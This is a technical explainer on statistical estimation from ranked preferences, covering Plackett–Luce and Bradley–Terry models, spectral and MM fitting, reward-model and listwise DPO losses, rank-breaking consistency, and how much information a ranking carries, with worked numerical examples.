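Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, give another way to find the maximum-likelihood weights. They treat the items as the states of a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states at rates that depend only on the current one. Whenever an annotator chooses item i from a list that also contains j, the analyst increases the rate of jumps from j to i by 1 / (total weight on the list). The chain therefore tends to move from items that lose to items that win. If the analyst sets the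 rates using the maximum-likelihood weights, the long-run share of time the chain spends at each item is proportional to that item's weight.

This follows from the slopes. An item's share of a list is its weight divided by the total weight of the items on it. At a stage that i wins, observed minus expected choices is 1 minus i's share, or the combined share of the other items. At a stage that i loses, the difference is minus i's share. The slope is therefore zero when the other items' shares, summed over the stages i wins, equal i's shares summed over the stages it loses. With the jump rates above, the first sum is the flow of walkers into i and the second is the flow out, and the two balance at every item in the long run.

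The rates depend on the weights, which the analyst is trying to find. Maystre and Grossglauser's quick method, Luce Spectral Ranking, starts by treating all items as equal. For ABC, BCA and ACB, each choice from three answers adds 1/3 to the rate from each rejected answer to the chosen one, and each choice from two adds 1/2. The walker leaves A for B at rate 1/3 and for C at rate 1/2, and moves to A from either B or C at rate 2/3. In the long run, it spends 16/36 of the time at A, 11/36 at B and 9/36 at C. Dividing by C's share gives estimated weights of 1.78, 1.22 and 1, which are closer to the peak than the first MM step.

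This single pass is already consistent. On any list, annotators choose i with probability proportional to w(i), so jumps from j to i happen at a rate proportional to w(i) and jumps back at a rate proportional to w(j). If the walker's time is divided in proportion to the true weights, the flows between i and j cancel, whatever factor the analyst applies to that list. Treating all items as equal makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it in the long run. In a dataset where 5,000 people each ranked ten of 100 kinds of sushi, the single-pass estimates typically differed from the maximum-likelihood utilities by 0.034.

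To reach the peak itself, the analyst recalculates the rates with the new weights and repeats. On 1.1 million pairwise comparisons of 16,187 YouTube videos, this method took 12 rounds and about seven minutes, while MM took 8,680 steps and more than six hours. On the sushi rankings, both methods finished in about a second or less.

Maystre and Grossglauser suspect that the structure of the comparison graph explains the difference. In the sushi data, almost every kind of sushi appears in a list with almost every other kind, but the YouTube graph is close to splitting into separate parts. When they split each sushi ranking into five separate pairs, which made the graph sparser, MM became much slower but their own method hardly slowed down. Their method depends on Luce's choice axiom, and they say it doesn't carry over to other models such as Thurstone's.

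### From separate items to features

Estimating a separate utility for each answer is of little use for an answer that nobody has ranked. These utilities also can't be estimated from a single list, because a single list always fails Hunter's condition. A developer may have only one list for each prompt. Regressing utility on features shared by answers to many prompts avoids both problems.

In the earlier example, A has two useful tips, B one and C none. If each tip adds θ to an answer's utility, the log-likelihood depends only on θ, and its slope is the number of tips in the chosen answers minus the expected number. For ABC, BCA and ACB, the chosen answers have six tips in total. If θ is zero, the expected number is five, so θ should be positive. The expected number reaches six at θ = 0.29, which gives utilities of 0.58, 0.29 and 0. Lists from other prompts would add terms to the same slope.

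The log-likelihood stays concave because the utilities are still linear in θ. The estimate now diverges if some set of coefficients sorts every list in the order its annotator gave, because doubling those coefficients would always improve the fit. With a single feature, one list that ranks a better-scoring answer below a worse one can prevent this, but with thousands of features the analyst usually needs a penalty or a bound on the coefficients.

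Economists call this regression the exploded logit because it expands a ranking of K products into K−1 choices. Beggs, Cardell and Hausman used it in 1981 to estimate demand for electric cars from people's rankings of hypothetical designs. In 2008, Xia and colleagues applied the same likelihood to search engines in a method called ListMLE. It trains a function to score documents for a query so that sorting by score reproduces the training rankings as closely as possible.

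A reward model likewise estimates the utilities of answers to prompts. Training minimises its K-wise loss, which is the negative Plackett–Luce log-likelihood with the network's scores as the utilities.

Suppose a reward model already scores A, B and C at 1.39, 0.69 and 0, the true utilities in the running example, and an annotator ranks them BAC. The slopes of the log-likelihood with respect to the scores are −0.37 for A, +0.71 for B and −0.34 for C. Training passes these slopes back through the network and adjusts its parameters to raise B's score and lower the other two. A's score falls even though the annotator put it above C. The model already gave A a high probability of beating C, so that win pushes A's score up less than failing to come first pushes it down.

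The time to compute the loss grows in proportion to K, the number of items in the list, although there are K! possible orders. The program works from the bottom of the list upwards and adds one exponential to a running total at each place.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this loss for a reward model in which only the final layer is trained, so the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They limit the size of the weights so that an estimate exists. They also prove that the full-ranking estimator is more efficient than splitting each ranking into all its pairs, as was done for OpenAI's InstructGPT.

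When the whole network is trained, the loss is still convex in the scores but no longer in the network's parameters, so training isn't guaranteed to find the best fit. A large enough network can also memorise the training lists and keep widening the gaps between scores, as happens when every annotator returns the ranking ABC.

### Direct preference optimisation with lists

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model itself on preferences, mainly pairs, using the same kind of likelihood. They start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this training. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. If r(y)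 is the reward for answer y to a prompt, π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives that answer, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, the best possible model is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z, the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z exactly is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^470 possible answers of 100 fragments each. Even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

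Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so β log Z adds the same constant to the reward of every answer on a list and has no effect on the ranking probabilities. In terms of weights, each answer's weight is v(y) = (π(y) / π_ref(y))^β multiplied by Z^β, and this common factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction at each stage. What remains is

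P(ranking) = v(1) / (v(1) + … + v(K)) × … × v(K−1) / (v(K−1) + v(K))

The listwise loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. For K = 2, it is the pairwise loss that most developers know as DPO.

A toy example with three possible answers shows the cancellation. Suppose the reference model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, β is 1, and the weights are 4, 2 and 1. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so Z is 1.9 and the best model produces the answers with probabilities 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Dividing these by the reference probabilities gives 2.11, 1.05 and 0.53, which are the original weights divided by 1.9, so the probability that A comes first is still 4/7. C remains fairly common in the best model's output despite its low reward because the reference model produces it half the time.

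The Z factors cancel because all the answers in a list respond to the same prompt. If a list mixed prompts, the factors would differ between answers and wouldn't cancel.

Writing rewards this way doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, any reward function equals exactly one function of the form β log(π / π_ref), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Using this form fixes the constant for each prompt, but only by convention.

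The slopes are again observed minus expected choices, now multiplied by β and backpropagated through the answers' log probabilities. As the model fits a list better, the expected choices approach the observed ones and the updates shrink. Rafailov and colleagues found that this matters, because a simpler method that raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of the others with constant weight could make a language model degenerate.

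When the order of a list is certain, the listwise loss never quite stops pushing the utilities apart, because the likelihood keeps rising as the gaps between them grow. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, train models with this loss on video captions whose order is known by construction. A language model adds one error after another to an accurate caption, so each version is worse than the one before and no annotator would ever reverse the order. In practice, they stop after 1,000 training steps and add a small amount of ordinary next-word training to keep the generated text from collapsing.

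Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, build protection against wrong labels into the loss. They give most of the weight to the loss for the observed ranking and a fraction ρ to the loss for the worst possible ranking. They prove that the worst ranking is the model's own order reversed, so finding it doesn't require checking all K! orders.

This change also keeps the utility gap finite when A always beats B, whereas the ordinary loss pushes their utilities apart without limit. With ρ = 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives A a 90 per cent chance of winning, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. The developer's choice of ρ sets the size of this gap, much as a bound or a prior would.

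## Splitting a ranking into pairs

Many analysts split each ranking into pairwise comparisons and treat these as independent results, instead of fitting the ranking as a whole. This step is called splitting, or rank-breaking. For example, the ranking ABC becomes A over B, A over C and B over C. The all-pairs split keeps all K(K−1)/2 pairs from a ranking of K items and weights them equally, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

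The analyst then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the pairs. In the lists ABC, BCA and ACB, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. The weights that best fit these nine results are 2.55, 1.60 and 1, while the full-ranking estimator gives 1.82, 1.22 and 1 for the same lists. Three lists are too few to show which method is better, and with enough rankings both converge to the true weights of 4, 2 and 1.

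Splitting is popular partly because software for pairwise comparisons is easy to find, and partly because splitting can save time. If everyone ranks the same ten items, the analyst needs only 90 numbers, which record how often each item beat each other item. Once these are counted, fitting the model takes no longer for a million rankings than for a hundred. Splitting saves less time when training a reward model, because each prompt has its own answers and the counts stay small.

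### Why dependent pairs can still work

The pairs from one ranking are not independent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, three independent comparisons would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, 18 per cent of the time. A ranking never contains a cycle, so an analyst who treats its pairs as independent is maximising a composite likelihood rather than the probability of the data. A composite likelihood multiplies correct probabilities for parts of the data and ignores the dependence between the parts.

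The estimates converge to the truth because each pair, taken alone, has the same probabilities in a full ranking as in a separate comparison. As with whole rankings, the slope for an item is its number of wins minus the number the model predicts. In 105 typical rankings, A beats B 70 times and C 84 times, for a total of 154 wins, which matches the Bradley–Terry prediction with the true weights. The expected slope is zero at the true utilities even though the pairs depend on each other, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

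The composite log-likelihood is also concave, so if the comparison graph is connected, it has no other peak in the long run. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, prove that an estimator of this kind is consistent if and only if the true utilities are the only point where the expected slope is zero.

Pairs from the same ranking are dependent, so software that treats them as independent reports standard errors that are too small. With 1,000 rankings of A, B and C, software that assumes 3,000 independent comparisons reports a standard error of 0.061 for the utility gap between A and C, but the correct figure is 0.069. The error grows with the length of the list. For K equally good answers, the true variance is (K+1)/3 times the reported one, so with nine answers the standard errors should be 1.8 times as large. Analysts can correct them with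 a formula that uses how much the slopes vary between rankings, or by resampling whole rankings instead of single pairs.

Hajek and colleagues also study a split that avoids the dependence by keeping only disjoint pairs, which have no item in common. In the race that defines the Plackett–Luce model, the finishing times of A and B are independent of those of two other answers, so the results of disjoint pairs are also independent and the usual standard errors are correct. However, a ranking of nine answers then yields only four comparisons instead of 36. The analyst also has to choose the pairs without looking at the ranking, for example at random, because pairing first place with second and third with fourth would bias the estimates.

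### The rule for consistent splits

An analyst might want to keep more than the disjoint pairs but fewer than all of them. In 2014, Hossein Azari Soufiani, David Parkes and Lirong Xia worked out which splits are consistent under the Plackett–Luce model. Their rule, as described in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016), is that an analyst who compares the item in some position with any item below it must compare it with every item below it and weight those comparisons equally. The analyst can skip a position entirely or give different positions different weights.

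Azari Soufiani and colleagues used an estimator that matches predicted averages to observed ones. For estimators that maximise a composite likelihood, Khetan and Oh showed that splits obeying the rule give consistent estimates, and Zhao and Xia proved that no other splits do, as long as every pair of items has equal weight.

The rule follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which keeps the odds between A and B at 2 to 1 at every stage where both are available. Comparing the chosen item with all the items it beat preserves those odds. If the analyst keeps only some of these comparisons, based on where the losing items rank, later stages affect which wins are counted.

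The table shows the results of applying six splits to 105 typical rankings of A, B and C. Each cell gives the wins for the better and the worse answer, followed by the odds.

| Positions compared | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 70 to 35 (2) | 84 to 21 (4) | 70 to 35 (2) |
| First against second and third | 60 to 30 (2) | 60 to 15 (4) | 30 to 15 (2) |
| Second against third | 10 to 5 (2) | 24 to 6 (4) | 40 to 20 (2) |
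| First against third | 20 to 6 (3.33) | 40 to 5 (8) | 24 to 10 (2.4) |
| First against second | 40 to 24 (1.67) | 20 to 10 (2) | 6 to 5 (1.2) |
| Neighbours only | 50 to 29 (1.72) | 44 to 16 (2.75) | 46 to 25 (1.84) |

The top three splits follow the rule and give the true odds of 2, 4 and 2. The other three break the rule, and collecting more rankings wouldn't correct their odds.

Keeping only the best and worst answers from each ranking exaggerates the differences between answers. Annotators put A first in 60 rankings and C first in 15, which gives the correct odds of 4 to 1. When A comes first, C finishes last if it loses to B, which happens two-thirds of the time, whereas A finishes last in only a third of the rankings where C comes first. The split therefore keeps the A–C pair from 40 of the 60 rankings with A first but only five of the 15 with C first, which doubles the odds to 8 to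 1.

With three items, the weights estimated from this split converge to values proportional to each item's true weight divided by the sum of the other two. For A, B and C these are 4/3, 2/5 and 1/6, or 8, 2.4 and 1 after rescaling. The estimates fit the biased odds perfectly, so testing the Bradley–Terry model's fit to the pairs would not detect the bias.

The bias can be much larger in longer lists. Zhao and Xia prove that the best-against-worst split fails for any list of three or more items, using an example with one item of weight 2 and the rest of weight 1. The estimated odds between the better item and any other converge to K:1, where K is the length of the list. With nine items, one that people prefer by 2:1 appears to be preferred by 9:1.

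Keeping only neighbouring pairs has the opposite effect. When A comes first, C is more likely to finish third than second, so the split discards most of A's wins over C. But when C comes first, A usually comes second, so the split keeps most of C's wins over A. The odds shrink to about 1.72 for A over B, 2.75 for A over C and 1.84 for B over C. No set of weights can produce these odds exactly, because the odds of A over C would have to equal the product of the other two, which is about 3.17. The best-fitting weights are about 2.9, 1.8 and 1.

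The only pairs in a list of three are the two neighbouring pairs and the best-against-worst pair, so the two biases cancel exactly when the list is split into all its pairs.

Zhao and Xia prove the rule by induction on the length of the list. Suppose a split is consistent for a list of ten. If one item is overwhelmingly better than the rest, it almost always takes first place, so the comparisons among the last nine places must be consistent on their own. Similarly, an overwhelmingly bad item shows that the comparisons among the first nine places must be consistent. If the rule holds for lists of nine, only the weight on first place against last could still break it. If it did, subtracting the part of the split that obeys the rule would leave a best-against-worst split, which is inconsistent.

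### Choosing the weights

Analysts can also weight pairs of items rather than positions. Zhao and Xia show that the estimates stay consistent if a win for A over B has the same weight as a win for B over A, and if the pairs with positive weight connect all the items. For example, an analyst can count every comparison between A and B twice, whoever won, but counting only A's wins twice would turn odds of 2 to 1 in A's favor into 4 to 1.

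Consistent splits can still give different estimates from the same data. Suppose two annotators rank three answers as ABC and CBA. When everyone ranks the same answers, the all-pairs estimates depend only on each answer's average place. All three average 2, so their weights are equal. The full-ranking estimator gives B 1.41 times the weight of A or C, because B lost twice in choices among three answers, which is weak evidence against it, and won twice in choices between two.

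The all-pairs split doesn't account for this difference between the stages. In an example with the same two rankings, Zhao and Xia give first-stage comparisons a weight of 1/3 and second-stage comparisons a weight of 1/2. B's estimated weight is then 1.5 times that of A or C, much closer to the full-ranking estimate.

The choice of positions also depends on the noise. Zhao and Xia prove that if the noise is normal, the only consistent split weights all pairs of positions equally. Normal noise is symmetric, so a ranking follows the same kind of model whether it is read from the top down or the bottom up. A rule that compares each item only with those below it would favour one direction. The all-pairs split is therefore the only one consistent with both Gumbel and normal noise, although the analyst must still use the right formula for the pairwise probabilities.

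### Datasets that keep only the best and worst answers

The best-against-worst split is common in research on language models. According to *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025), many academic studies generate several answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

If human rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, keeping only the extremes produces the bias in the table. It raises the share of labels that agree with the true order from 71 per cent, when all pairs are used, to 80 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, fewer reversals imply larger utility gaps, so the estimated gap rises from 1.39 to 2.08 between A and C, and from 0.69 to 1.20 between A and B.

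This exaggeration doesn't change which answer looks best, but it matters when developers weigh rewards against a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Larger gaps have much the same effect as a weaker penalty. Developers can't fully undo this by strengthening the penalty, because the split exaggerates the gaps by different amounts. It multiplies the gap between A and B by 1.7, between A and C by 1.5, and between B and C by 1.3.

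The calculation doesn't directly apply to labels from a reward model, which normally gives the same answer the same score every time. Without reversals, the labels for one prompt don't show how large the utility gaps are, whichever pairs the developer keeps.

A similar bias can still appear across many prompts. Suppose every prompt has one answer of each of three kinds, with true weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the reward model's score for each answer has an independent Gumbel error. Each score is fixed, but the errors vary between prompts, so the rankings as a group follow the Plackett–Luce model. Training on only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers would then give weights of 8, 2.4 and 1. Real scoring errors probably aren't independent, since a reward model may overrate the same kind of answer every time, but choosing the highest and lowest scores will still tend to select answers with large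 errors.

Developers who have a full ranking can easily avoid the selection bias by comparing the best answer with each of the others. This satisfies the rule and produces K−1 pairs per prompt.

### Partial orders

Khetan and Oh write that for partial orders, in which annotators leave some items unranked relative to each other, the all-pairs estimator is inconsistent, with an error that stays above zero even with infinite data. Because their remark is about partial orders, it does not contradict the result for the all-pairs split.

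For example, suppose annotators see A, B and C and name only the worst. If they name C, the analyst knows that A and B both beat C but not which of the two is better. In 105 typical rankings, C comes last 64 times, B 30 times and A 11 times. Taking every available pair gives A 64 wins over C and C 11 wins over A, so the odds are 5.8 to 1 instead of the 4 to 1 that full rankings would give. The odds differ because the data contain only comparisons with last place, which leaves out the comparison between A and C in the 30 rankings where B comes last.

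Khetan and Oh's solution uses separators, which are items that divide all the others into those above and those below, with at least one below. The analyst compares each separator with everything below it, at equal weight, and discards the remaining pairs. In one of their examples, a partial order over six items contains 13 pairs. Only the items in first and fifth place are separators, so the analyst keeps five comparisons for the first and one for the fifth, and drops the other seven.

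In a complete ranking, every item except the last is a separator, so the method keeps all the pairs, and this split is consistent. When annotators name only the worst of three answers, there are no separators, so no consistent split exists.

The analyst could still use the exact likelihood, but for partial orders this can take a lot of computation because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the complete rankings compatible with the partial order. If each annotator reports only which item is in tenth place, the nine items above it could be in any of 362,880 orders. The consistent split needs only one comparison for each item below tenth place.

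A companion paper by Khetan and Oh, *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016), offers a compromise between speed and the amount of information used. It also uses comparisons between groups, such as A and B together over C, and a number M limits the size of the groups. Setting M to 1 gives the usual pairs, which are the fastest to process but leave the information in the larger groups unused.

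### When rank decides which pairs are observed

Sometimes the analyst receives only pairs and doesn't know how they were selected. Suppose annotators look at three answers, discard the weakest and record only which of the other two they prefer. Every recorded pair is a real preference, but a pair appears in the data only if both answers ranked in the top two.

Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017) study this problem in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*. They assume that each person forms a complete ranking and that a random process then reveals the items at two positions in that ranking. The choice of positions doesn't depend on which items occupy them.

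In one example, three items have weights of 14, 5 and 1, and only the top two in each ranking are observed. The strongest item should beat the weakest 93 per cent of the time, but it wins only 76 per cent of their observed comparisons. The middle item should beat the weakest 83 per cent of the time, but it wins only 56 per cent. A weak item reaches the top two mainly when it has done unusually well, so the data overrepresent its good results.

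The observed odds fit the Bradley–Terry model with weights of about 3.2, 1.3 and 1, so the problem again doesn't show up in the fit. The analyst can fix it by recording which other items were available. If the analyst knows that C was on the list and missed the top two, they can add back the comparisons between C and each of the top two items.

If every pair of positions is equally likely to be revealed, there is no bias, because choosing two positions at random is the same as choosing two items at random. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues tested this with 5,000 people's rankings of the same ten kinds of sushi. They used each method to produce an overall order from all the pairs, then tried to recover that order from one pair per person. Random pairs of positions led to better estimates than always using the same two positions.

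Even biased pairs can reveal the order of the items. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that, under the Plackett–Luce model, the higher-weighted of any two items wins more than half of their observed comparisons, whichever two positions the process reveals. With enough data, ranking the items by how many others each one beats by a majority therefore recovers the true order. They had no such proof for the Bradley–Terry estimates, but in simulations with three to seven items, these recovered the order slightly better than the other methods. Recovering the order was hardest when the two positions were next to each other.

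The guarantee for the order depends on the model. In another of their examples, one of three items comes first in 80 per cent of rankings and last in the rest. If the process reveals only second and third place, that item appears only when it is last, so it loses every observed comparison. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the same selection would cause no bias.

### Simulations of splits and whole rankings

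Zhu and colleagues prove that the full-ranking estimator is more efficient than the all-pairs split in large samples, where the errors of both are approximately normal. The variance of the full-ranking estimator reaches the Cramér–Rao bound. Calculating the variance of the all-pairs estimator requires accounting for the dependence between pairs, and this variance can't be lower than the bound.

A simulation with three features also compared the estimators, drawing the features and true coefficients from normal distributions. It used lists of four and nine answers and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimators approached the true coefficients as the number of rankings grew, but the full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine answers than with four.

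Zhu and colleagues' guarantees for finite samples seem to favour splitting, because the error bound for the full-ranking estimator grows with the length of the list. They think their proof is probably too pessimistic, and the simulation supports this view.

Zhao and Xia's simulation also measured computing time. They generated complete rankings of ten items, with true utilities drawn evenly between 0 and 5, and averaged the results over 50,000 trials. At the extremes of this range, annotators would prefer the better item by odds of 148 to 1. They compared three methods:

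- Khetan and Oh's consistent split
- the same split, refitted with more weight on pairs of items that the first fit placed close together
- two rounds of Maystre and Grossglauser's random-walk method, which uses whole rankings

With many rankings, the random-walk method was the most accurate and the slowest, and Khetan and Oh's split was the fastest and the least accurate. The reweighted split came second on both measures. It weighted each pair by a rule of thumb, 1/(estimated utility gap + 4), so a pair with no gap counted 2.25 times as much as a pair with a gap of 5. Zhao and Xia couldn't calculate the best weights efficiently, because those weights depend on the unknown utilities and on an average over all 3.6 million possible orders of ten items.

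## How much information a ranking carries

If an annotator has already put A above B and B above C, A's place above C adds no information. A ranking of nine answers therefore contains 36 pairwise results but carries less information than 36 separate comparisons. How much less depends on the measure. If the nine answers are equally good, the ranking has an entropy of 18.5 bits and carries as much Fisher information about the utilities as 12.3 independent comparisons. Fisher information matters most for estimating utilities because it determines the size of the errors.

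### Implied pairs, bits and Fisher information

The easiest measure to calculate is the number of pairwise comparisons a ranking implies, which is K(K−1)/2 for K texts. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) uses it to argue that one ranking of a small group of texts can replace many separate comparisons. A ranking of 100 texts implies 4,950 comparisons, but most of them follow from others.

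Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a ranking of K texts has at most log₂ K! bits, which it reaches when all K! orders are equally likely. For 100 texts, the maximum is about 525 bits. Each pairwise comparison gives at most one bit, so an annotator who never makes mistakes needs at least about 525 comparisons, on average, to sort 100 texts when all orders are equally likely. This is far fewer than the 4,950 needed to compare every pair.

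For answers A, B and C with weights 4, 2 and 1, a ranking has 2.24 bits of entropy, against a maximum of 2.58. Much of this entropy is noise, since an analyst who already knew the weights would still have 2.24 bits of uncertainty about the next ranking and would learn nothing about the utilities from seeing it.

Fisher information measures only how much a ranking helps to estimate the utilities, so it can be close to zero even when the ranking reveals a lot about the order of the answers. If all six orders of three answers are equally likely beforehand, an error-free ranking gives 2.58 bits about their order but no information about the sizes of the gaps between their utilities.

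If answers A, B and C had weights of 10,000, 100 and 1, annotators would return the ranking ABC 98 per cent of the time, and the entropy of a ranking would be only 0.16 bits. With n rankings, the variance of the estimated gap between A and B would be about 101/n, compared with 3.4/n for three equally good answers, so the analyst would need about 30 times as many rankings to get the same standard error.

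These errors are absolute. As a percentage of the gap, the error is also large when the gap is very small. For a single pair, the percentage error is smallest at a gap of about 2.4, where annotators prefer the better answer 92 per cent of the time.

### The exchange rate at equal utilities

The information in a ranking of K answers can be measured by the number of independent pairwise comparisons, spread evenly over the same answers, that would give utility estimates with the same variance. A useful starting case is answers of equal utility.

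Fisher information is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood, which for each answer is observed choices minus expected choices. At a stage with n equally good answers left, the annotator is expected to choose each of them 1/n times. The slope is 1 − 1/n for the chosen answer and −1/n for each of the other n − 1. The squares of these slopes add up to

(1 − 1/n)² + (n − 1)/n² = 1 − 1/n

The total for a single pair is 1/2, so a stage with n answers left carries as much information as 2(1 − 1/n) pairs. Comparing totals is enough here because, when the answers are equally good, the information is divided equally among them on average. With three answers, the first stage is worth 4/3 of a pair and the second is worth one pair, so the full ranking is worth 7/3 pairs.

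Adding up the stages from n = K down to n = 2 gives the exchange rate:

one K-ranking = 2(K − H_K) independent pairs, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

The same rate of 2(K − H_K) comparisons per K-ranking follows from the information matrix that Hajek and colleagues use to prove their lower bound on estimation error. At equal utilities, a K-ranking contributes (K − H_K) / (K(K−1)) units of information to each pair of items, or (K − H_K)/2 in total over the K(K−1)/2 pairs. A separate comparison contributes 1/4 to one pair, so the ranking carries as much information as 2(K − H_K) comparisons spread evenly over the pairs. For K = 2, H_K is 1.5 and the formula gives one comparison, as it should.

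The table compares the measures. All its values are calculations for equally good answers that follow the softmax model.

| Answers in the list | Implied pairs | Entropy (bits) | Full ranking, in independent pairs | Best answer only, in independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.58 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.58 | 3.83 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 190 | 1.98 |

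The measures are close for three or four answers and diverge for longer lists. The number of implied pairs grows with the square of the list length K, entropy grows roughly as K log K, and Fisher information grows only in proportion to K. Each extra answer adds a little less Fisher information than two pairwise comparisons would.

The number of pairwise comparisons a ranking is worth changes somewhat when the answers differ in quality. For A, B and C with weights 4, 2 and 1, and comparisons spread evenly over the three possible pairs, a ranking is worth 2.5 comparisons for estimating the gap between A and B, 2.4 for A and C, and 2.3 for B and C. A thousand rankings therefore estimate the gap between A and C about as precisely as 2,400 separate comparisons, although the rankings contain 3,000 pairs.

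### Asking only for the best answers

Choosing the best answer from a list is the first stage of a ranking. If all K answers in the list have equal utility, this choice carries as much information as 2(K−1)/K independent pairwise comparisons, which is less than two for any K. An analyst can record the choice of one answer out of nine as eight pairwise wins, but together they carry only as much information as 1.78 independent comparisons.

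If annotators name the best m answers in order, the value is the sum of the first m stages:

2(m − H_K + H_{K−m}) independent pairs

Naming the top three of nine items gives as much information as 5.2 pairwise comparisons, or 42 per cent of what a full ranking gives. Each early choice carries more information than a later one, but a full ranking adds five more choices after the first three. Setting m to K−1 gives the rate for a full ranking, because the last place needs no further choice.

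In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) found the same pattern for a learner that chooses which k of n items to show next. With a failure probability of at most δ, the learner must rank all n items correctly, except for items whose weights are within ε of each other, on a scale where the best item has a weight of 1. If it sees only the winner of each list, the number of lists it needs grows in proportion to (n/ε²) ln(n/δ), regardless of list length. If it sees the top m items in order, the number falls by a factor of m.

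*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) gives a similar result for finding a single near-best item and describes the lack of any benefit from longer lists as surprising. Both results ignore constant factors, so they don't rule out the gain of up to a factor of two that the exchange rate allows. They also agree with the top-m formula, which is close to 2m when m is much smaller than K.

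*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) considers a design fixed in advance, in which people pick the best item from each set. The size of the sets affects the error only by a constant factor, as it does when the items are chosen adaptively. It is best to spread the choices evenly over all possible sets.

When utilities differ, knowing only which answer an annotator likes best reveals little about the weaker answers. In the running example, an analyst who collected only first choices would need 1.4 times as many lists as one who collected full rankings to estimate the gap between A and B equally well, and 2.6 times as many for the gap between B and C. Annotators choose A more than half the time, and those choices don't show whether B or C is better.

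### What the all-pairs split loses

The all-pairs split is consistent but less efficient than the full-ranking estimator. Zhu and colleagues give large-sample variance formulas for both in a model with features. The comparison is simple enough to do by hand when each answer has its own utility and all the utilities are equal.

Each estimator in effect assigns points to each place in the ranking. With the all-pairs split, an answer's points are its number of wins minus the number expected by chance, so three answers get 1, 0 and −1. The full-ranking estimator adds up the slopes over the stages, which gives 0.67, 0.17 and −0.83 and puts second place closer to first than to last.

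The difference is larger in a list of nine. The all-pairs split gives every step the same weight, while the full-ranking estimator gives the step from eighth place to ninth eight times the weight of the step from first to second. An answer may be at the top because of the long high tail of Gumbel noise, but large negative errors are rare, so an answer in last place is probably bad.

The efficiency of the all-pairs split is the squared correlation between the two sets of points. For K answers, the average product of the points is (K−1)/4. The average squares are (K²−1)/12 for the all-pairs split and (K − H_K)/K for the full-ranking estimator. Dividing the square of the first quantity by the product of the other two gives

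efficiency = 3K(K−1) / (4(K+1)(K − H_K))

This ratio equals 1 when K = 2, because the two estimators are then the same. It is 0.96 for three answers, 0.94 for four and 0.875 for nine, and it approaches 3/4 as the list grows. With nine answers, splitting the rankings therefore requires about 14 per cent more rankings to match the full-ranking estimator. The growing loss matches the simulation by Zhu and colleagues.

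The loss is also small in the running example. With 1,000 rankings of A, B and C, the standard error for the gap between A and C is 0.068 with the full-ranking estimator and 0.069 with the all-pairs split.

When all items have equal utility, treating the pairs implied by a ranking of K items as independent understates the variance of the estimated utilities by a factor of (K+1)/3. For nine items the factor is 10/3, so an analyst who splits the ranking into its 36 pairs gets only as much information as 10.8 independent pairs would give. An analyst who fits the ranking as a whole gets the equivalent of 12.3.

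This overcounting also matters when lists have different lengths. If an analyst pools all the pairs, one ranking of nine answers counts as 36 separate comparisons and outweighs the shorter lists. Hajek and colleagues divide the weight of each pair from a ranking of K answers by K−1, so the nine-answer list counts as 4.5 comparisons. When the answers have equal utilities, weighting each pair by 3/(K+1) gives the most precise estimate, and the list then counts as 10.8 comparisons.

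### Cutting long rankings into disjoint pairs

A split can lose far more than a quarter of the information if it discards most pairs. Hajek and colleagues measured this in a simulation with 1,024 items. They generated between 16 and 128 full rankings, divided each at random into groups, and kept only the order within each group. The group size ranged from 512 down to two. With groups of two, each ranking became 512 disjoint pairs, so every item still appeared once per ranking. They then fitted the utilities by maximum likelihood.

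When all the utilities were equal, splitting the full rankings into pairs raised the squared error about fourfold. The predicted factor is 3.97, because a ranking of 1,024 equally good items carries as much information as 2,033 independent pairs, and splitting it leaves only 512.

When the utilities were spread evenly between −2 and 2, so that the best item beat the worst 98 per cent of the time, the squared error rose about sixfold. With this spread, random pairs often match a strong item with a weak one, and the result is easy to predict. In a full ranking, every item is also compared with others of similar strength. A rough calculation for very long lists with the same spread gives a factor of 6.1.

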